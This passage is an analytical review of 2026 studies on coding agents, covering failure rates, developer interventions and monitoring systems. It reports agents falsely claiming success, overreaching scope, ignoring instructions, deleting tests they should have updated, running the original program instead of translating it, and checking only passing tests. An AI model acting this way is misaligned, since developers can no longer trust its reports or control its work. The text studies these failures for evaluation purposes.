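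*Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) classifies work as abandoned when the user asks for one thing and then switches to another, and as failed only when the user explicitly disapproves. It gives agents no credit for either, which makes sense for estimating how much useful work they did. But work counts as abandoned whether the user changed their mind or the run was hopeless, so the label doesn't show whether the agent performed badly.

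**Unmerged pull requests.** A *pull request* asks a project's maintainers to add a set of changes to its code. The maintainers who reject it may not be the people who asked the agent for the work. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. Maintainers had merged 71.48% of them. The researchers chose 600 of the rejected ones to read, but 38 were no longer accessible.

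The largest group, 228 pull requests (38% of the 600), closed without meaningful human review. Another 142 duplicated work in other pull requests. Automated builds or tests failed in 99, and reviewers found incorrect or incomplete code in only 34. In nine, the agent did not follow a reviewer's instructions or misunderstood them.

Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, used the same collection but looked only at bug fixes. Of 326 pull requests that maintainers had closed without merging, 22.1% addressed a problem that another pull request had already solved, close to the share of duplicates that Ehsani and colleagues found. Technical faults were more common, at 39% compared with 22% in the Ehsani study. They included failed tests (18.1%), incorrect or incomplete fixes (15.3%), and build and deployment failures.

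The mix of agents in each sample may explain some of this gap. Ehsani and colleagues balanced their sample across the five agents, while Alam and colleagues sampled at random, and the reasons fixes went unmerged differed greatly between agents. More than half of Codex's unmerged fixes failed tests, while more than half of Devin's were closed after long inactivity.

In both studies, most rejected pull requests had no recorded technical fault, but that doesn't mean they were good. Maintainers may ignore a pull request because they saw at a glance that it was useless or because they had no time to look at it, and in either case they record no reason.

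### The sessions nobody recorded

The tool behind *SWE-chat* publishes a session's log along with the commit the session led to. If a developer abandons all the agent's output, there may be no commit, in which case the session never enters the dataset. Sessions that failed completely are therefore the most likely to be missing.

The average success score of the recorded sessions is 73.2 out of 100. If a fraction $a$ of all sessions went unrecorded, and those sessions had an average score of $z$, the true average would be

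$$73.2(1-a) + az$$

When Baumann and colleagues set $z$ to zero, the average falls to 65.9 if 10% of all sessions are missing, 58.6 if 20% are and 51.2 if 30% are. Ten percent would be about 2,000 sessions on top of the nearly 18,000 recorded. Missing sessions would also affect code survival. If they contained as much agent code as the others, a 10% loss would reduce coding efficiency from 59.4% to about 53%.

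A score of zero may be too low for the missing sessions, since a developer can learn something useful from a run and still throw away the code. If they score 30 instead, the average falls only to 68.9 when 10% of sessions are missing. Some may even have been successes, such as sessions where the agent answered a question well but no commit followed.

The real value of $a$ is unknown, but Anthropic's data offer a rough guide because they do not depend on commits. Among users with intermediate or better knowledge of the task, 8 to 9% of sessions did not achieve even part of the goal. If *SWE-chat* is missing all such sessions and no others, counting them would lower its average to about 67. For novices the failure rate was 23%, which would lower the average to about 56. The first estimate is probably closer, since *SWE-chat* is unlikely to include many novices. It may still overstate the drop,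 because *SWE-chat* does contain some failures, including several low-rated sessions in which the agent produced work or commits unrelated to the request.

### When correcting the agent costs more than doing the work

Of the developers surveyed, 38% work without an agent when correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves. They make that decision before they start, but the same comparison applies after a failed attempt.

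Suppose that one more correction costs the developer $c$ minutes, including writing the message, waiting and checking the result. It has a chance $p$ of solving the problem. Finishing the work by hand costs $h$ minutes. If she tries one more correction and takes over when it fails, her expected cost is $c + (1-p)h$. This is less than $h$ when

$$p > \frac{c}{h}$$

If a correction takes a developer five minutes and doing the work by hand would take 30, another attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above about 17%. That threshold stays the same even if she has already spent an hour.

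The chance of success falls with each failure, because each one makes it more likely that the agent's approach cannot work. In the earlier example of an agent retrying, there was a 20% chance at the start that the approach was a dead end and, if it wasn't, a 40% chance that each attempt would succeed. The chance that the next attempt works is then 32% at first, 19% after three failures and 14% after four, so the developer should take over after the fourth failure. These numbers are illustrative, and real developers presumably rely on a feeling that the agent is getting nowhere.

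False reports make each correction more work. If the developer could trust the agent's account, she could skip much of the checking. Once the agent has wrongly announced success, she has to test the feature herself every time, which raises $c$ and leads her to take over sooner. A survey respondent described another part of the work as spending "more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions".

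The same rule explains the high takeover rate for overreach. Undoing an unwanted edit may take ten seconds, while asking the agent to remove it takes at least a minute. The ratio $c/h$ is then at least six, which no probability of success can exceed, so the rule favors taking over. Taking over is no longer faster if the unwanted changes are mixed with useful ones in twenty files, because the developer has to separate them by hand.

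For a developer who doesn't know the code, $h$ can be very large. She may be unable to take over, so she has to keep correcting the agent or abandon the task. This may be one reason novices abandon troubled sessions so much more often. Developers can also lower their standards, and the code they accept as a result counts as having survived in a commit record. Half of surveyed developers agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

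## What the stops show about agent judgment

Whether a stop counts against an agent's judgment depends on what the agent knew. An agent that edits the wrong database has judged badly if the developer or a configuration file had named the right one. If only the developer knew which one was right, the agent lacked information, although it could have asked. By this standard, most of the breakdowns developers complained about in 2025 and early 2026 seem to involve poor judgment. Experiments show that a better decision based on the same information can rescue many failing runs. The number of stops is a much worse guide to judgment, because it can fall when agents improve, when developers pay less attention or when an agent gives up early.

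### Missing information or poor judgment

The causes that Tang and colleagues assigned to misalignment episodes can be grouped by where the necessary information was.

| Where the information was | Causes | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| In the conversation | Failure to follow a clear instruction (36.49%), scope overreach (9.47%), lost context (4.30%), default habits (2.44%) | 52.70% |
| In the project, if the agent had looked | Premature action | 11.11% |
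| With the developer | Underspecified request | 15.36% |
| Impossible to tell from the log | Cannot determine | 26.85% |

The shares add up to 106% because 6% of episodes have two causes. Allowing for this overlap, the agent had the information or could have looked for it in 58 to 64% of episodes. That would still be a majority even if every undetermined episode were the developer's omission. But the majority is uncertain because cause is one of the LLM judge's less reliable labels.

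Identifying the largest cause, failure to follow a clear instruction, also depends on hindsight. The judge found direct evidence in the log for 94.18% of these failures, but it read each instruction together with the complaint that followed. After a developer writes "I said minimal", the original request for a small change looks clearer than it may have been at the time.

Many of the undetermined episodes involve faulty code or false reports. The judge could not identify a cause for about half of the episodes of each type, often because the evidence was in files or test results outside the log. For example, an agent that falsely reports a successful deployment may have ignored an error message or may never have received one.

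Lost context is the clearest case of an agent mishandling information it already had. In some sessions, the agent went back to an earlier visual style after the developer had changed it, or deleted a file the developer had asked it to keep. The harness may be partly responsible if it dropped the instruction from the model's context.

These percentages cover only complaints, so they leave out developers who stopped an agent because they had enough help or had changed their minds. They also come from sessions in which a developer could object after every turn. Results differed in a translation project with much less supervision.

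In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) used teams of agents to translate six programs of about 6,000 to 23,000 lines from C to Rust, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors common in C. One agent did the translation, others tested and reviewed it, and a manager agent gave feedback and escalated the problems it could not solve. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours. All six translations passed every test the researchers had supplied, and 62 to 92% of separate tests the agents had never seen.

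A person intervened 29 times in total, or about once every ten hours.

| Reason for the intervention | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying the task | 10 | Success means passing all the tests, not some of them |
| Clarifying the workflow | 7 | The agents should continue as long as they are making progress |
| Correcting misbehaviour | 6 | An agent removed 21 tests that it should have updated |
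| Making a design decision | 3 | Which unsafe system functions to drop and which to wrap in safe code |
| Fixing a system problem | 3 | An agent timed out |

Clarifications and design decisions account for 20 of the 29 stops, and misbehaviour for only six. But the agents didn't necessarily lack information in all 20 cases, since a human programmer would probably have assumed that a translation should pass all its tests. Wang and colleagues think better instructions and escalation rules could in principle have prevented every stop except the three design decisions, which required someone's preference.

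The six cases of misbehaviour also exclude most of what went wrong. The testing and reviewing agents rejected false claims of completion before any person saw them. Another agent handled routine problems that the manager escalated, such as temporary connection errors or badly formatted output, and resolved 96 of the 125 escalations. The other 29 went to one of the researchers, who was the only human involved in all six projects and already knew the system well.

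### Changes from 2025 to 2026

Tang and colleagues found that misalignment episodes became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026. They fitted a straight line to the number of episodes per developer message, and it fell by 0.000264 per day, which comes to about 12 fewer episodes per 100 messages over about 450 days.

Part of the decline comes from the growing share of command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes. But the average rate is 13.2 per 100 in code editors and 5.1 on the command line, so even a complete switch to the command line would explain a drop of only about 8 per 100. The rest must have other causes, such as better agents, easier tasks or developers who complained less.

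Constraint violations and false reports made up a growing share of the remaining episodes. This does not mean that agents broke rules more often, because

$$\text{violations per message} = \text{episodes per message} \times \text{share that are violations}$$

Agents probably broke fewer rules per message in 2026 than in early 2025, but they improved less at following rules than at writing code. If the average rate over the period was no higher than the 13.2 episodes per 100 messages in editors, the fitted line fell from at most about 19 to about 7. The share of episodes that were violations would have had to rise more than two-and-a-half-fold to cancel out that decline, which is unlikely because it averaged 32% in editors and 49% on the command line.

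Tang and colleagues suggest training as one possible explanation for the difference, but they did not test it. Whether code passes its tests is easier to measure and reward than whether an agent obeys a developer's rules or reports honestly.

The evidence for this explanation is stronger on whether agents follow constraints than on whether they report honestly. The share of constraint violations grew significantly both in editors and on the command line, as the explanation predicts, but the rise in false reports was not significant in either.

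Even the growth in violations has other possible causes. Developers may have stated more rules as they delegated more, or become less tolerant of violations once the code usually worked.

Tang and colleagues also report that constraint violations and faulty code appear in the same session only 0.71 times as often as chance would predict, and conclude that obedience and technical skill are distinct. Some of this gap comes from combining data across products, because violations are concentrated in command-line sessions and faulty code in editors. Based on each problem's share of episodes, the combined ratio would be about 0.92 even if the two problems were unrelated within each setting. The labelling probably lowers the ratio further, because most episodes have only one symptom, so a session with a single episode usually can't show both problems.

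Testing the explanation properly would require comparing similar models with different training. The data do not allow this, because SpecStory's exports do not record which model the developer used, and Claude models produced 94.9% of the labelled responses in *SWE-chat*. The explanation is plausible, but the trends would look much the same if developers had simply started giving agents more rules.

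### Revealing the requirements gradually

An experiment can show what an agent would have done with better information, which session logs cannot. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 75 tasks from three coding benchmarks, each in two versions. In one, the agent received all the requirements at the start and worked alone. In the other, a language model played a developer who began with a vague request, inspected the agent's files and added or corrected requirements one at a time. Both versions used the same tests to check whether the final code was correct.

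The simulated developer imitated the expert nitpickers in *SWE-chat*, who give short, precise corrections. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it had all the requirements and 26.7% when it had to work with this developer. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. Both models also took more than three times as many steps when they worked with the developer.

Another version of the experiment complicates what looks like strong evidence that agents handle gradual instructions badly. Raghavendra and colleagues replaced the nitpicker with a neutral simulated user who gave the requirements more readily, in about half as many exchanges. The figures in the last two columns come from a single run of each version, so they differ slightly from the averages above.

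| Model | All requirements at the start | Neutral user | Nitpicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% |

For the two strongest models, most of the drop had already happened with the neutral user. The nitpicker lowered their scores by only another 4 to 7 percentage points, or three to five tasks, so something besides the slow arrival of requirements must have lowered them. For instance, a simulated user may leave out an exact function name that the tests expect, or the extra planning and reporting may distract the agent.

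The strongest models were good at working out what the developer wanted. Some of their first plans, based only on the vague opening request, covered more than 80% of the eventual goals. By the end, the code from Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 addressed more than 90% of the goals on average. However, code could address a goal and still fail the tests, which required it to be correct.

GPT-5.5 labelled the causes of failure in 287 unsuccessful agent runs. About a third of the labels were for technical bugs, and another third were for requirements that the simulated developer had stated but the agent never implemented. Misinterpretations and bad assumptions made up about 14%. About 12% were for requirements the developer had never mentioned, so those failures were not the agent's fault.

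When an agent forgets a requirement it was given, that is good evidence of poor judgment, or at least of poor attention. Technical bugs reflect skill more than judgment. If the labels are roughly right, few of the failures come from missing information, although a model still does much better when it has the full requirements.

In most runs, Kimi K2.6 submitted its work after the developer's first correction, before the developer could add anything else. This left few corrections to count, so a count of corrections would make it look like the easiest agent to work with.

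### Replaying real sessions

Unlike *SWE-INTERACT*, which uses an invented developer, *SWE-WhatIf* imitates real ones. It replays a recorded session with a new agent and predicts how the original developer would have responded. Resending the old messages would not work because, for example, a complaint about an early commit makes no sense if the new agent has not committed anything.

The simulator therefore extracts what the developer wanted, what would have satisfied each request and what prompted it. After each turn, it checks the new agent's work against these notes to decide which requests the agent has met, which the developer would now raise and whether the developer would give up.

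To test the simulator, the researchers replayed 89 sessions with two versions of the same agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5.5. They told one version to avoid the actions that the real developer had objected to and the other to repeat them. They scored each replay as

$$\text{score} = s \times \frac{n_{real}+1}{n_{sim}+1}$$

where $s$ is the share of the developer's goals that the agent met, and $n_{real}$ and $n_{sim}$ are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated developers sent after the opening request. An agent that meets the same goals with fewer corrections gets a higher score.

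The version that avoided the objectionable actions had a win rate of 66.3%. It did better on 52 tasks, worse on 23, and tied on the rest. Developers therefore seem to object to behaviour that makes sessions longer or less successful. But this version had advance information about what would annoy the developer, and the original agent did not. The result shows that avoiding these actions helps, but not that the original agent should have known to avoid them.

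The score would probably have separated the two versions more clearly with a more accurate simulator. In 52% of replays, the simulator asked for at least one piece of work that the real developer never requested. It also treats anything developers did not complain about as accepted.

The researchers then compared five models on 58 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall, but the order depended on how the developer gave instructions. GPT-6 Sol ranked first on the 26 tasks with detailed opening requests and third on the 32 with brief ones. It also ranked first when events during the session, such as a failed test, led to no new requests, and fourth when they did. Each model attempted each task only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

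If the pattern is real, the same agent can seem to have better judgment with some developers than with others. A developer who writes long specifications might rarely need to correct GPT-6 Sol, while one who works out the details along the way might correct it often.

Sixteen developers also watched replays of their own sessions without knowing which agent was which, and 14 changed their rankings of the agents. Twelve concluded that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their work. Their earlier opinions apparently came partly from the models' reputations, which may also affect how closely people supervise a model.

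### One plan before the first edit

An agent may fail because it lacks information or because it drew the wrong conclusion from what it found. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities more clearly than the studies of simulated developers. Its system waits until an agent first tries to edit the project's source code. In recorded runs by Qwen3-coder, a small open-weight model, the first attempt came after a median of 60% of the actions, once the agent had read files, reproduced the bug and run tests.

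PAUSE blocks the edit and sends the record of the run to a second model, the planner, which cannot open files or run commands. The planner writes one repair plan based on what the agent has already seen, and the agent continues with the plan in its context. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner, Qwen3-coder's success rate rose from 50.2% to 65.0% on the 500 Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified. On a benchmark covering nine other languages, the rate rose from 28.3% to 43.0%.

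Patel and colleagues also restored 223 of Qwen3-coder's failed runs to just before the first edit and let the agent try again.

| What the agent received | Failed runs that then succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0% |
| A message to reconsider its reasoning | 5.8% |
| A plan from a separate copy of its own model | 5.4% |
| A plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.9% |
| A plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.4% |

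Every planner worked from the same kind of record, so extra facts about the project don't explain the gap between 5.4% and 35.4%. In about a third of the failures, the agent had already gathered enough evidence for a stronger model to find a way forward. Some of the gap may come from knowledge rather than judgment, since GPT-5.6 Sol may know the benchmark's popular libraries better or may have seen the fixes during training.

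In the second row, telling an agent to think again helped only slightly more than letting it continue, so a developer who stops a run and writes "that's wrong, try again" may gain very little. Explaining which part of the code is at fault gives the agent information it can use.

Many of these runs would not have looked wrong to a person watching. Patel and colleagues compared PAUSE with LivePlan, a system that asks for advice only when it detects signs of trouble, such as repetition or a lack of progress. LivePlan reached 61.8% on SWE-bench Verified, 3.2 percentage points below PAUSE. The difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison shows that advice can help without waiting for visible trouble.

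Bad advice can also make an agent fail at a task it would otherwise complete. The researchers restarted 178 runs that had originally succeeded. Without a plan, ten failed, which shows how much results vary by chance. Ten also failed with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol, but 26 failed with plans from a weaker planner. A mistaken developer could presumably do similar damage by interrupting an agent that was on the right track.

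### Checking every action

HiSentinel intervenes more often. In *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues trained small models to read each action an agent proposes and allow it, send the agent back with advice, or pause the run to ask a person. A larger model first learned to judge actions using the rest of the run, including its outcome. The small models then learned to imitate those judgments without seeing what happened after each action.

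On 50 tasks, the larger of the two small models raised Qwen3-coder's success rate from 30% to 44%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved less, from 60% to 66%, or three more tasks. The researchers removed important details from the requests for another 100 tasks, so the agent sometimes needed to ask for them. On those tasks, Qwen3-coder improved from 23% to 33% and Sonnet 4.6 from 58% to 61%.

In one example, an agent had to suppress a warning about missing documents in certain cases. It proposed an extra condition that would not have stopped the program from reaching the warning. HiSentinel blocked the edit and prompted the agent to make a more focused correction. The agent read the code again, moved the check to the right place and passed all the tests.

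HiSentinel intervened 242 times across Qwen3-coder's 50 tasks. Zhao and colleagues judged 109 of these interventions helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. With HiSentinel, eight tasks succeeded that had failed without it, and one failed that had succeeded without it, a net gain of about one success for every 35 interventions. Most of the interventions judged helpful did not change the final result.

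The gain is also fragile. When HiSentinel reused earlier computations to save time, only 13 of 896 matched decisions changed, but the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 18. A difference of a few tasks between two systems may therefore mean little.

Even so, HiSentinel did far better than a system that gave advice every five steps. That system intervened 284 times, rescuing one task and ruining six, which suggests that frequent interventions don't make up for poor timing.

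That moment may come before anyone can see a problem. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,184 failed command-line runs. In half of them, the agent had made its decisive mistake by the seventh step. The runs typically became impossible to save around step 12, and the first visible failure appeared around step 16. A developer who waits for an error message before pressing Esc would usually be too late to save such a run.

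### Whether developers hold agents back

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic argues that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". If so, some stops reflect developers' caution rather than agents' mistakes.

Anthropic's main evidence is that its own staff's interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude's longest turns also lengthened steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that people were gradually giving existing models more freedom.

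Anthropic adds a comparison with tests by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable, since METR measured how long a person would need and an agent may finish the same task much faster. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make similar arguments. All three companies benefit when people delegate more work to AI.

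The internal figures are encouraging, but interventions could have fallen by 39% because the agent improved or because developers paid less attention. A hypothetical developer who steps in only when she notices a mistake would intervene less in either case.

| | Mistakes per 100 turns | Share she notices | Interventions | Mistakes she misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 |
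| Later, with a better agent | 6.1 | 80% | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| Later, with less attention | 10 | 49% | 4.9 | 5.1 |

The last two rows have the same number of interventions, but the developer misses about four times as many mistakes in the final row. Inattention is a realistic possibility, since the paid testers described earlier refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on.

A better agent is the more likely reason Anthropic's staff intervened less, because the success rate doubled and unnoticed mistakes should have lowered it. The success rate is not a fully independent check, because Claude judged how difficult each task was and whether it had succeeded, and it could miss the same mistakes as the developers. The rate also covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention count covers all sessions.

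The fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session does not show that the earlier interventions were unnecessary, because the agent may have improved and needed less help. An overhang exists only if developers stopped runs that would have gone just as well without the interruption.

The tasks also changed. In its later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that the share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months, while the estimated value of a typical task rose by about 25%. Debugging often involves repeated corrections, so doing less of it could reduce interventions even if the agent stayed the same. More valuable tasks might increase them.

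There is better evidence that routine approvals hold agents back. Anthropic reports that, at business customers that have adopted auto mode, the people who use it complete about 25% more pull requests. These users chose auto mode, so they may have been more productive anyway, and a pull request may contain poor code. Wang and colleagues' translations also show that agents can work for ten hours at a time without a person if thorough tests and other agents check their work.

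Interruptions that correct a mistake can help. Agents solved more tasks when PAUSE and HiSentinel stopped them than when they ran uninterrupted. Meta's Wink reduced developer interventions by correcting agents sooner.

A low intervention count can be misleading, as Wang and colleagues' largest translation shows. They normally reduced a program to a simple version, translated that, and then restored the removed features one by one. For the 23,000-line program, this took 11 interventions, and the result passed all 83 supplied tests.

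The researchers also tried translating that program all at once. The first attempt needed no interventions and passed 11 tests. The agent initially ran the original C program instead of translating it, and after the system caught this, the manager agent decided the task was too hard and gave up. In the second attempt, the researchers prevented the manager from giving up, so it told the other agents to check only the tests that already passed. That attempt needed two interventions and passed 50 tests.

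Fewer stops are good evidence of better judgment only if the tasks, the level of supervision and the standard for success stay the same. A direct test would be to copy a session when a developer presses Esc, let the copy continue without the developer, and compare the two results. Researchers would need many copies of each session because results vary between attempts. On a second attempt without any help, 4% of Qwen3-coder's failed runs succeeded and about 6% of its successful runs failed.
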